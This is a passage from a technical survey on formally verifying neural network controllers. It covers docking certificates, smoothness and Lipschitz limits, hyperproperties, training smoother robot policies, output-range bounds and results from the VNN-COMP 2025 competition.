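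Each intermediate goal consists of the final goal and all states where the inner certificate has V ≤ β, except states designated unsafe for that certificate. This set can include states in which the deputy is moving, as it usually is when it arrives from farther out, even though the inner controller's official starting states are all at rest. The proof for a single certificate applies to any state with V ≤ β, so the inner controller can take over safely. There are finitely many stages, and each ends after finitely many steps, so the deputy must eventually dock.

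Composition can also shorten the proved deadline. For the cart, one stage can bring |x| from 10 to 2 and another from 2 to the goal, both with V = |x|. In the outer stage, V falls by 1 per step, so the stage takes at most 8 steps. In the inner stage, V must fall by 1.9 and falls by at least 0.05 per step, so the stage takes at most 38 steps. The total bound is 46 steps, compared with 198 for a single stage calculated in the same way.

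For the spacecraft, five stages covering squares with sides [−3, 3], [−5, 5], [−7, 7], [−9, 9] and [−11, 11] produced a verified controller in about 5.7 hours. The last square has more than 13 times the area of the largest square that a single certificate covered. The 5.7 hours counts only the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so achieving it would require running the attempts in parallel and keeping the first to succeed. Using the average time for the final stage instead gives a total of 7.7 hours.

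Someone also has to choose the intermediate regions, and using more stages can take longer. Reaching [−7, 7] took 2.8 hours on average with three stages and 4.4 hours with five.

### What the docking proof leaves out

The proved deadline is extremely long. With ε = 10⁻⁷, it allows ten million steps for each unit of V's range outside the goal. At one step per second, that is about 116 days, but most of the networks in the table docked in 50 to 60 steps. The verified controllers probably dock far sooner than this deadline, since V fell by at least 0.0001 at every sampled state, but the proof does not establish this. A shorter deadline would require a larger ε relative to the range of V. Multiplying V by ten would not shorten the deadline, because V's range would grow by the same factor as ε.

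The certificate also does not constrain what happens after the deputy reaches the goal. Suppose the cart's controller outputs +20 whenever |x| ≤ 0.1. All three conditions still hold, because V only has to decrease outside the goal, but the cart jumps to about 20 as soon as it arrives. Mandal and colleagues define the task as avoiding unsafe states forever, but their conditions prove only "safe until goal". This is enough if docking ends the run, for example because a latch then holds the two craft together. Otherwise, the proof needs another condition for states in the goal.

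### Enforcing safety and checking liveness afterwards

Sun and Shoukry (2021) separate the two requirements in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*. They guarantee safety during training and verify liveness only afterwards.

The method uses the fact that a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. It divides the state space into cells and the possible linear pieces into groups, then computes which cells the system might enter next from each cell under each group. Working backwards from the obstacles, it discards a cell if every group might lead from it to an obstacle or a discarded cell. Each remaining cell therefore has at least one group that keeps the system among the remaining cells.

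They then train a small network for each cell. After each round of training, an optimisation step called projection adjusts the weights of the network's last layer so that all its linear pieces within the cell belong to a permitted group, while changing the network's output as little as possible. Safety therefore holds for unlimited time, no matter how badly the training goes.

Sun and Shoukry state that projection cannot enforce liveness in this way. They instead use the map of cells to find groups that might lead to the goal, favor those groups in training, and verify the result. If verification fails, retraining only some of the small networks may be enough. Their liveness requirement has a deadline, so it is formally a safety property. But whether a run has met the deadline depends on both its location and the time elapsed, and their cells record only location.

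The difficulty comes from their method more than from liveness itself. For the cart, safety permits any action with −10 ≤ x + u ≤ 10, including not moving. A designer who already has V = |x| can add the condition |x + u| ≤ |x| − 0.05 outside the goal. Both conditions limit each single action, and any controller that obeys them is safe and reaches the goal. In general, a suitable V is not known in advance, and Mandal and colleagues spend most of their computing time looking for one.

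Separating the requirements helps when training falls short. Sun and Shoukry's controller may then fail to reach its goal, but it will still avoid the obstacles, whereas if the search for a joint certificate fails, neither property is proved.

### Larger regions and several vehicles

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of the research programme that worked with the Stanford team on docking, describes the proof as state of the art. It adds that the work shows that current methods are limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple dynamics.

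Kresse and colleagues have since verified docking from much farther away. Both coordinates start between 70 and 120 metres, and the deputy may already be moving at up to 0.28 metres per second in each direction. They keep the same speed limit and goal square, and check the limit between control steps as well. They computed reachable sets instead of using a certificate, continuing for more than 850 one-second steps until every set had reached the goal. This gives a deadline of roughly a quarter of an hour, far more informative than one of many days.

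Their three controllers each took between 15 minutes and just over an hour to repair and verify. One had been safe in every simulated run but still needed changes in five cells before it passed. Another passed unchanged. The third had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the start region, and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Its average reward rose slightly after the repair, from 3.00 to 3.06, so the repair did not make it worse at docking. Like Mandal and colleagues, they treat a run as finished once the deputy has docked.

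The design of these controllers explains part of the improvement. Each cell has one fixed action, so the verifier does not have to approximate a neural network at every step. Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on the ordinary neural network in the competition's docking benchmark, using a much shorter task of 40 steps. Four, including their own, gave no conclusive result, and the other two did not support the problem.

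When several vehicles share a space, a single V would need all their states as inputs, which soon makes it too large to train or verify. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each vehicle its own Lyapunov function for progress and its own barrier function for safety. They also require each vehicle to stay in its goal after arriving, a requirement missing from the docking certificate.

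The functions are linked, so that one vehicle can give way to another. Suppose two vehicles have Lyapunov functions V₁ and V₂, which change at rates of at most −2V₁ + V₂ and V₁ − 2V₂. The first vehicle may move away from its goal for a while if V₂ is more than twice V₁. But by adding the two limits, we see that V₁ + V₂ changes at a rate of at most −(V₁ + V₂), so the total keeps falling and both vehicles approach their goals.

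## Smoothness: limits on how fast actions change

A reach-while-avoid proof limits where a system goes, but the controller may still switch back and forth between extreme actions. This oscillation wears out components in real machines and can be dangerous. According to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026), trained controllers are prone to it because they often react strongly to tiny changes in their inputs.

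Researchers use "smooth" for at least four different things:

- Lipschitz limit: for any two inputs, the actions differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The smallest L that works is the controller's Lipschitz constant.
- Step limit: in every run, each action differs from the one before it by at most a fixed amount.
- Conditional limit: whenever the recent inputs have changed by less than one fixed amount, the action changes by less than another.
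- Smoothness statistic: a number calculated from recorded actions, such as their standard deviation.

### Lipschitz limits and step limits for the cart

The cart's controller, u = −0.5x clipped to [−1, 1], has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 because its action changes half as fast as the position between −2 and 2 and is constant elsewhere. The largest change in action between steps is also 0.5, when the cart moves from 2 to 1 and the action goes from −1 to −0.5.

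The two numbers are the same because the cart moves at most 1 per step. In general, if the input changes by at most M per step, a controller with Lipschitz constant L changes its action by at most L × M per step. On a plant whose state could move by 3 per step, the same controller could change its action by up to 1.5. A Lipschitz limit therefore limits how much the action changes per step only if the input's change per step is also limited.

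A Lipschitz limit also bounds the effect of sensor errors. If the position reading is wrong by up to 0.1, the action is wrong by up to 0.05. Two successive readings can then differ by up to 1.2, so the action can change by up to 0.6 per step.

A Lipschitz constant can be too small. With u = −0.01x, the cart takes 459 steps instead of 13 to get from x = 10 to the goal. Some plants are impossible to control if the constant is below a certain value. Suppose the track slopes away from zero on both sides, so that x' = 1.2x + u, and the controller outputs 0 at x = 0. If its Lipschitz constant is 0.2 or less, |u| is at most 0.2|x|, so |x'| is at least |x| and the cart never gets closer to zero. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that jointly trains a Lyapunov function and a controller with a preset Lipschitz limit. Its conditions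 for success include a limit large enough for the controller to control the plant.

### A conditional limit for a racing car

Verma and colleagues proved that, in the program that controls acceleration in their simulated racing car, the last two actions differ by less than 0.49 if the last six engine-speed readings changed by less than 0.006 in total. They used automatic tools, but the program is short enough to check by hand.

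Let r₀ be the newest engine-speed reading, r₁ the one before it, and so on. The program computes

u = 3.97(s − r₀) + 0.01[(s − r₀) + (s − r₁) + … + (s − r₄)] + 48.79(r₁ − r₀).

Here, s is the target engine speed, which is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The three terms respond to the current gap between the engine speed and s, the sum of those gaps over the last five readings, and the latest change in engine speed.

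Suppose that s stays the same from one step to the next. Let d₁ be the newest change in engine speed, r₀ − r₁, let d₂ be the change before that, and so on. The action then changes by

−52.77d₁ + 48.78d₂ − 0.01(d₃ + d₄ + d₅),

where 52.77 is 3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79. The sizes of the five changes add up to less than 0.006, so the action changes most if the newest change accounts for all of it. This gives at most 52.77 × 0.006, or about 0.317.

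If the car also crosses the line at 0.001, s moves by 0.04. This shifts the first term by 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159 and the second by 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.002, or about 0.161 together. The total is at most 0.477, which is below the limit of 0.49. The simulator then clips the action to a fixed range, but clipping never increases the difference between two numbers, so the limit still holds.

The printed formula adds up readings that come after the two actions, but the explanation beside it refers to the last six readings. The limit holds only if the readings come before the actions.

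The program has no Lipschitz constant as a function of track position, because its action jumps by 0.161 when the car crosses the line, however small the sideways movement. The program still satisfies the smoothness property, because the jump is within the limit. Because of the jump, the limit could not shrink towards 0 even if the engine speed were steady. The theorem also does not apply when the engine speed changes quickly. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single change of 0.02 in the newest reading can move the action by more than 1.

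Verma and colleagues state a similar theorem for steering, with the same limit of 0.006 for track position and a limit of 0.11 on the change in steering. The theorem does not hold for either steering program printed in the paper. If five readings of 0 precede a reading of 0.005, one program's steering changes by 0.255 and the other's by 0.237. The same calculation as above gives valid limits of about 0.306 and 0.285. A misprint in the programs or in the limit could explain the difference.

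### Measuring smoothness from recorded actions

Verma and colleagues also measured the standard deviation of all steering actions in a race, interpreting lower values as smoother steering. On one training track, it was 0.1312 for the program and 0.5981 for the neural driver. On the other, it was 0.2483 for the program and 0.9008 for the neural driver.

But standard deviation measures how widely the actions spread, not the order they come in. If a driver turns the wheel from −1 to 1 in 1,000 equal steps, the standard deviation is about 0.58, close to the neural driver's, although no step exceeds 0.002. If another driver alternates between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation is only 0.1, lower than the program's, although the steering changes by 0.2 at every step. A track with sharper bends would also raise the standard deviation, even if the driver turned the wheel gradually.

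Verma and colleagues are probably right that the program drives more smoothly. The standard deviations alone do not establish this, but a plot of part of one race shows the program steering much more steadily.

More recent work uses statistics that depend on the order of the actions. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) average the squared change between successive actions. This gives 0.000004 for the slow turn and 0.04 for the alternation. Kwak and Hwang split the action sequence into oscillations of different frequencies and add up their sizes, giving more weight to faster ones.

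Any average can still be low despite a rare large jump. If the steering is constant for 1,000 steps apart from a single change of 1, the average squared change is 0.001, a fortieth of the value for the alternation. A step limit of 0.2 would reject the jump and allow the alternation.

### Why a Lipschitz limit involves two runs

Step limits and conditional limits on recent inputs are safety properties because any run that violates one does so at a definite step. A Lipschitz limit is different because it compares the actions at two inputs that may never occur in the same run.

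Suppose the cart's controller clips its action to [−0.8, 0.8] when |x| ≤ 5 and to [−1, 1] when |x| > 5. The action is −0.8 at 4.99 and −1 at 5.01, and the difference is the same for pairs of positions even closer to 5, so the controller has no Lipschitz constant. However, a cart at 5.01 moves to 4.01 in one step, and no run visits two positions that close together on opposite sides of 5. Within any single run, the actions at two positions never differ by more than half the distance between them, and successive actions differ by at most 0.4, which is less than for the original controller. The jump is visible only when two runs are compared, such as those from 4.99 and 5.01.

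*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of such requirements. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its runs. Whether a system may have one run can therefore depend on its other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if every violation is visible in at most k finite beginnings of runs and can't be repaired by extending those runs or adding others. Ordinary safety properties correspond to k = 1. A Lipschitz limit is a 2-safety property because two evaluations are enough to prove a violation.

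Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, counts robustness as a hyperproperty, in the sense that disturbances do not make a system deviate far from its expected course. HyperLTL, a logic for hyperproperties, adds "for all runs" and "there is a run" to temporal logic. If the logic is extended to compare numbers, a limit for the cart could read

∀r ∀r′ □(|x_r − x_r′| ≤ 0.1 → |u_r − u_r′| ≤ 0.05),

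which means that whenever two runs are within 0.1 of each other at the same step, their actions differ by at most 0.05. Formulas with only "for all runs" are relatively cheap to check on systems with finitely many states. Each switch between "for all" and "there is" can add another exponential to the cost.

A limit on a smoothness statistic can be a property of single runs or a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on a system's average response time. The limit is a property of single runs if the average must be low in each run, and a hyperproperty if the average must be low across all runs. No finite set of observed runs can refute the hyperproperty, because further runs with quick responses could always bring the average down. The same is true of a limit on the average change in action across all runs.

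### Checking two copies of a network together

Clarkson and Schneider proved that a system has a given k-safety property exactly when k copies of it, running side by side, have a corresponding ordinary safety property. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, apply this idea to neural networks. They build one larger network from these parts:

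- a small network that generates the pair of inputs;
- two copies of the network under test, one for each input;
- a small network whose output is at least 0 exactly when the pair meets the requirement.

For the cart, the larger network could take as inputs a position x from −10 to 10 and a shift τ from −0.1 to 0.1. The generator passes on x and x + τ, clipped to the permitted range. The copies compute the actions u₁ and u₂, and the final part computes 0.05 − |u₁ − u₂|. A verifier must prove that this number is never negative, which is an ordinary step-wise property of the larger network. The extra parts need only standard network components, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a). To check a Lipschitz limit, the generator passes on any two positions x₁ and x₂, and the final part computes 0.5|x₁ − x₂| − |u₁ − u₂|.

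The version with a fixed shift is called global robustness. A Lipschitz limit implies global robustness, but a controller can be globally robust without one. For example, the controller that jumps at 5 has no Lipschitz constant, but it is globally robust for shifts of 0.1 and action changes of 0.2. Most verification research deals with local robustness, which limits how much the output can change near one known input. Each evaluation can then be compared with a known answer, so one copy of the controller is enough, but the result doesn't cover inputs far from the known ones.

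Controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as the turn advisories of ACAS Xu, need a modified definition of smoothness. If any two nearby inputs had to produce the same action, the controller would have to choose the same action everywhere. Boetius and Leue describe two solutions. One limits how much the network's score for each action may change between nearby inputs. The other adds an output that marks inputs close to where the action switches, and the same-action rule does not apply to those inputs.

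Two copies are harder to verify than one. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and a verifier treats the copies as independent. The first action is then between −0.5 and 0 and the second between −0.55 and 0.05, so the computed difference is up to 0.55, eleven times the true maximum. Splitting the range into pieces of length 0.02 lowers this to 0.06, but no finite number of pieces lowers it to 0.05. In the Lipschitz check, some pieces always contain pairs with x₁ = x₂, where the permitted difference is 0 but the computed difference is usually positive.

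A verifier can avoid this by treating each combination of on and off ReLUs as a separate case. The network is linear within each case, so the difference can be computed exactly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and two copies of it have up to 4ⁿ.

Boetius and Leue did not test their construction. They report that the tools of 2017 could not feasibly verify global robustness, but that specialised methods have since succeeded. The verification competition's new file format also makes such problems easier to share between tools, because it lets a property apply one network more than once.

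### Estimating a Lipschitz constant

Calculating an upper bound from the network's weights takes less computation. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a layer's weights, this constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) lists constants of 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid function.

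In the cart's two-unit network, the hidden layer has weights −0.5 and −0.5, with a spectral norm of √0.5. The output layer has weights 1 and −1, with a norm of √2. The product is 1, twice the true value of 0.5. The slope of the controller is −0.5(s₁ − s₂), where each s is 1 if its ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, so the two units' contributions have opposite signs and cancel when both are on. The product bound is too high because it allows for these contributions to add up.

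In larger networks the error can be enormous. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite cases where the product bound was too high by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. They also give a simple example:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is a million, but z is always 0, so the true constant is 0.

The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing the weights and bias going into the cart's first ReLU by 100 and multiplying that ReLU's outgoing weight by 100 leaves the controller's actions unchanged, but raises the product bound from 1 to about 50. Searching for the best such scaling can improve a bound with little computation.

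A tighter method, LipSDP, uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. It uses the fact that the slope of each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. For the cart, −0.5(s₁ − s₂) is then at most 0.5 in size, so the bound is exact. But the method ignores biases, so it would still return 0.5 if both hidden units had the same bias, even though they would cancel and the action would be constant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the method with a restriction on one of its matrices, because other researchers had found counterexamples to a version without that restriction.

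Kuang and colleagues compared the methods on a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits:

| Method | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layers | 26.78 | not given |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| Semidefinite programming (ECLipsE) | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling alone achieved more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. These numbers are all upper bounds, so the true constant may be lower. Methods that compute the constant exactly take exponential time in the worst case.

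With a Lipschitz constant, a finite number of tests can prove a property for every input in a range, and a tighter bound on the constant reduces the number of tests needed. For example, testing the 81 positions 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, ..., 10.0 is enough to prove that the cart's action is negative everywhere from 2 to 10. The action is −1 at each tested position, and every other position is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the action there is at most −1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.975. A looser bound requires more closely spaced tests, and for a controller with six inputs, a bound ten times too high would multiply the number of tests by about a million.

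Some networks have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. For example, the usual form of self-attention, the central component of transformers, becomes more sensitive as its inputs grow, though it has a finite constant on any bounded set of inputs. Even where a global constant exists, a local one for the inputs of interest can be much smaller.

A global bound and the local rate of change can also move in opposite directions. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that setting some of a controller's weights to zero never raises a certain global bound, but notes that a tighter local bound has no such guarantee. For the cart, removing the output weight of the second ReLU lowers the product bound from 1 to about 0.71. But at x = −5, where the action was constant, it now changes half as fast as the position.

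### Training smoother controllers

Many developers encourage smoothness by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes. The right size for the penalty depends on the task, and too large a penalty harms performance. Other methods add a penalty to the training loss instead. This penalty typically measures how much the controller's action in one state differs from its actions in similar states, and the methods differ in how they choose the similar states.

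CAPS, from 2021, adds random noise to the current state. L2C2, from 2022, chooses states at random from a region whose size depends on how far the system moved in its last step. In Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, two states count as similar if both could have followed the same previous state. The network learns to predict its next action from the previous state, and training pulls the actual action towards the prediction.

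ASAP also uses a penalty from Grad-CAPS, a 2024 method, based on aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁ for successive actions a. The expression is 0 for the slow, steady turn and has magnitude 0.4 for the alternation between −0.1 and 0.1, so the penalty applies to back-and-forth motion but not steady change.

Kwak and Hwang compared these methods on simulated tasks. The table shows their results for a one-legged hopping robot and a two-legged walking robot, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Lower smoothness scores mean smoother actions.

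| Method | Hopper reward | Hopper smoothness score | Walker reward | Walker smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.344 | 2,014 | 1.686 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.193 | 1,967 | 0.342 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |

ASAP reduced the score by about 90% for the hopper and 80% for the walker, and by 43% on average over six tasks. Its effect on performance is less clear. The hopper's reward fell by 7% and the walker's rose by 18%, but the rewards had standard deviations of roughly 1,000.

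Smoother actions helped most in a task that required precision, where a simulated robot arm reached its target with an average error of 0.62 centimetres instead of 0.90. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average reward hardly changed but its standard deviation doubled. Kwak and Hwang suggest that the penalty limited exploration, so that some training runs did not learn the task properly.

LipsNet instead changes the network itself, rescaling its output to control how sharply the action responds to the input. This takes extra computation whenever the controller runs. With SAC, another standard algorithm, LipsNet's smoothness scores were 0.838 for the hopper and 0.915 for the walker, compared with 0.856 and 0.823 for an ordinary network. Adding ASAP lowered LipsNet's scores to 0.381 and 0.485.

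### Results on physical robots

Kobayashi and Yamanaka investigated why L2C2 has so little effect. The method gives more weight to sampled states close to the current one, and measures closeness by the variable that differs most. With 30 state variables, at least one usually differs by nearly the maximum, so almost every sample counts as distant and gets a low weight. The measure of difference between actions also levels off for large differences, so the penalty does little to improve the worst cases. Finally, the method averages over all samples, although a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair.

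They corrected all three problems and tested the new version, L2C2-v2, on three simulated tasks with two training algorithms. L2C2-v2 made the actions smoother in all six combinations and improved performance in five. But in a task that rewarded a four-legged robot for running as fast as possible, stronger smoothing made the robot slower.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka also tested Lipschitz-constrained policies, a method that penalises the slope of the controller at sampled states. In one case the method caused jitter when the sensors were noisy, which they attribute to its focus on extremely small changes in the input. Such a penalty can also miss a jump, as it can with the cart controller that jumps at 5, because the slope is never more than 0.5 on either side.

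Kobayashi and Yamanaka then trained a controller for a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The robot had to move forwards, backwards and sideways and turn in both directions, with short pauses between commands. In ten trials, it followed commands about as accurately with this controller as with the ordinary one, while its joints moved more smoothly and used less energy. The penalty helped even though the ordinary controller's reward already included terms for smooth motion. In a harder demonstration, without the pauses and with twice the sideways speed, the robot fell with the ordinary controller but not with the smoother one.

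Less sensitivity is not always what a robot needs. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, wanted a humanoid robot to give way when something pushes it. Their learned controller chooses target positions for the joints, and a simpler controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. For a single joint, the effective stiffness is

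k(1 − j),

where k is the stiffness of the spring and j is how far the target moves for each unit that the joint moves. If k is 100 and the learned controller ignores the push, then j is 0 and the stiffness is 100. If the target follows the joint with j = 0.6, the stiffness is only 40. An ordinary Lipschitz limit pushes j towards 0 and so can't make the joint softer than the spring. He and Nakamura therefore limit the stiffness itself, with different limits for different directions.

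They tested the approach by pulling the robot's hand, hitting it with a 2.5-kilogram weight on a rope, and having the robot step on a foam pad. They report better stability, less oscillation and lower energy use. However, their limits are targets for training, which penalizes only the sampled states that exceed them, so other states may still do so.

### Guarantees built into the network

The experiments with these penalties measured smoothness but did not prove a limit on how fast actions change. Training on samples could easily miss a range as narrow as the one in the faulty cart controller.

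A network's design can guarantee smoothness by making large Lipschitz constants impossible. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) does this for controllers that learn to imitate recorded actions. Each layer has a trainable limit on its weights, and training keeps the network's overall Lipschitz constant at a value chosen in advance. This limit holds for every input, including those absent from the recordings.

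*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* combines a limit on how fast actions change with a certificate that the closed loop settles. If the real plant differs from its model by at most a known amount, the method can treat the difference as a disturbance. The reliability of the guarantee then depends on how reliable the estimate of that amount is.

Such designs need a bound that is easy to compute and reasonably tight, since a loose one makes the network much less responsive than necessary. Kuang and colleagues found that the simple product bound can work well if the network replaces ReLU with the pair of functions cos x and sin x. A small change in x always moves the pair by the same distance, so no unit can switch off and make the bound loose. For the same Lipschitz limit, their networks classified more accurately in most tests, by the measure used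 in training, than networks based on semidefinite programming and other established designs. The tests covered standard learning tasks, not controllers.

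## Universal bounds: limits on actions for every input

A smooth controller can still choose extreme actions. For example, u = −0.5x without clipping has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.5, but its action at x = 1,000 is −500. A universal bound limits the actions themselves. It names a set of inputs D and two numbers a and b, and requires

a ≤ π(x) ≤ b for every x in D.

"Universal" means that the bound covers every input in D, including inputs that no run produces. The bound is a step-wise property, so it holds even if the plant model is wrong, but it also rules out few faults. For example, the faulty cart controller moves the cart from x = 10 into an unsafe state, even though its actions lie between −1 and 1 for every input.

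### Limited and unlimited domains

A bound means little without its domain, because many networks have no finite bound over all real inputs. Amir and colleagues illustrate network verification with a small network that has two inputs and two ReLUs:

y = 3 ReLU(2x₁ + 5x₂ + 1) − ReLU(−4x₁ + x₂ − 2).

If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is at least 2, both ReLUs are on and y = 14x₂ + 5, which grows without limit.

A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. If its input moves in a straight line forever, it eventually stays on one piece, where the output changes at a constant rate. The network has a finite bound over all inputs only if that rate is 0 in every direction. The cart's network meets this condition because its two ReLUs cancel exactly when x is below −2. Suppose training had left one output weight at 1.01 instead of 1, so that

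u = 1.01 ReLU(1 − 0.5x) − ReLU(−0.5x − 1) − 1.

For x below −2, the action would then be 1.01 − 0.005x. This is 1.06 at x = −10 and 6.01 at x = −1,000, and it grows without limit as x decreases. Training rarely produces exact cancellation, so a trained ReLU network generally has no finite bound unless something else limits its output.

If every input stays between fixed limits, the actions of any continuous controller have some finite bound. The usefulness of the bound then depends on its size and on whether the input set D includes everything the controller might receive. A bound for |x| ≤ 10 does not limit the action if a broken sensor reports a position of 500.

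### The bounds theorem for the racing car

Verma and colleagues proved universal bounds for their driving programs. If every engine-speed reading is between 0 and 1 and every track position is between −1 and 1, the acceleration action lies between −54.53 and 53.03. The steering action lies between −101.08 and 101.08.

The acceleration program is simple enough to find its exact range by hand. With r₀ as the newest engine-speed reading and s as the target speed, collecting the terms of the formula from the previous section gives

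u = 4.02s − 52.77r₀ + 48.78r₁ − 0.01(r₂ + r₃ + r₄).

The action is largest when s is 0.44, r₁ is 1 and the other readings are 0, which gives 1.769 + 48.78 = 50.549. It is smallest when s is 0.40, r₁ is 0 and the other readings are 1, which gives 1.608 − 52.77 − 0.03 = −51.192. The theorem is therefore correct, but its range is about 6% wider than necessary.

The program uses track position only to choose between the two values of s, so the same limits hold for every track position. The restriction on engine speed is necessary because a reading of 10 for r₁ could push the action above 480.

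Both extremes require the engine speed to jump between its lowest and highest values in a single step. If successive readings differ by at most 0.05, the range shrinks to between −4.85 and 4.21. This narrower bound describes normal driving better, but it does not cover a faulty sensor whose readings jump.

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "not very useful" in their simulator, which already clips actions to fixed ranges. They offer the theorem to show that such proofs are possible, and suggest that bounds could be critical in other environments.

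### Computing the range of a network's outputs

The range of a neural network is harder to find, because each ReLU can be on for some inputs and off for others. The true range of the two-ReLU network above is −2.2 to 24 when both inputs are between −1 and 1.

Interval propagation computes a range for each part of the network and combines the results:

- 2x₁ + 5x₂ + 1 lies between −6 and 8, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 8.
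- −4x₁ + x₂ − 2 lies between −7 and 3, so the second ReLU lies between 0 and 3.
- y therefore lies between 3 × 0 − 3 = −3 and 3 × 8 − 0 = 24.

The upper limit is exact, because y is 24 when both inputs are 1. The lower limit is too low because it combines a value of 3 for the second ReLU with a value of 0 for the first. The second ReLU reaches 3 only at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where the first is 4 and y is 9.

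Linear relaxation keeps track of how the ReLUs depend on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, using formulas that Li and colleagues give. When z is between −7 and 3, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.3z + 2.1, which joins its values at the two ends. In the other direction, ReLU(z) is never below αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Applying the upper line to the second ReLU and the lower line to the first gives

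y ≥ 3α(2x₁ + 5x₂ + 1) − 0.3(−4x₁ + x₂ − 2) − 2.1.

With α = 0, the lowest value of the right-hand side is −3, which is no improvement. With α = 0.02, the terms in x₂ cancel and the lowest value rises to −2.76. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN search for good values of α.

Splitting the domain also helps. If x₂ is divided into four strips of width 0.5, interval propagation gives lower limits of −1.5, −2, −2.5 and 1.5, so y is at least −2.5 overall. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes how random tests can guide the splitting. If a test has found an output of −2.1, three of the strips cannot produce a lower one, so the verifier only has to split the strip whose limit is −2.5.

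Exact optimisation treats each combination of on and off ReLUs as a separate case, as in the exact check for smoothness. This example has four combinations, and the lowest output is −2.2, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0.2.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −3 | 24 |
| Linear relaxation | −2.76 | 24 |
| Interval propagation on four strips | −2.5 | 24 |
| Exact optimisation | −2.2 | 24 |

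If a motor accepts any action down to −2.5, the network is within the motor's limits, but only the last two methods prove it. Exact optimisation gives the best answer, but Everett notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and that solving it often takes too long for networks of reasonable size.

Everett also points out that relaxations become looser as the set of inputs grows. This matters particularly for universal bounds, because D is usually the controller's whole operating range.

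### Results from the 2025 verification competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one benchmark in this annual competition that consists entirely of universal bounds. Its networks have two inputs between −2 and 2 and a single output. Verification tools had to decide whether the output always stayed on one side of a randomly chosen number. The networks have between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, though many of these are zero.

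Of the 32 proposed bounds, 15 were true and 17 were false. Four verifiers proved all the true ones and found counterexamples to all the false ones. Two others also refuted all 17 false bounds, but one proved only one true bound and the other proved none. A proof must cover every input in the square, whereas a single input is enough to refute a bound.

The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, on this benchmark and five others.

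| Benchmark | Number of inputs | Inputs covered | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | 2 | the whole square | 32 of 32 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | the whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | regions of the input space | 60 of 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | part of the input space | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | small changes to known images | 129 of 200 |
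| Vision transformers | 3,072 | small changes to known images | 125 of 200 |

The taxiing benchmark requires the controller's output to stay within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula, so the bound varies with the input. Engineers can then analyse the formula in place of the network. In the ACAS Xu benchmark, each property had a time limit of 116 seconds. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some took days and others never finished.

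The number of inputs explains much of the difference between the benchmarks. Dividing each input's range into ten gives 100 boxes for two inputs, 100,000 for five and 10³⁰⁷² for 3,072. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split the problem by whether individual ReLUs are on or off. The image results also look worse because the benchmarks' designers removed many easy cases. Network size matters less than one might expect. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these problems allowed changes to only a few pixels.

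The tool SobolBox also gave 32 correct answers on the output bounds. However, it only estimates a network's range, by sampling inputs and searching nearby for more extreme outputs. This estimate can miss a rare extreme, so it is not a proof. On a different benchmark, which encodes logic puzzles as networks, SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers out of 100.

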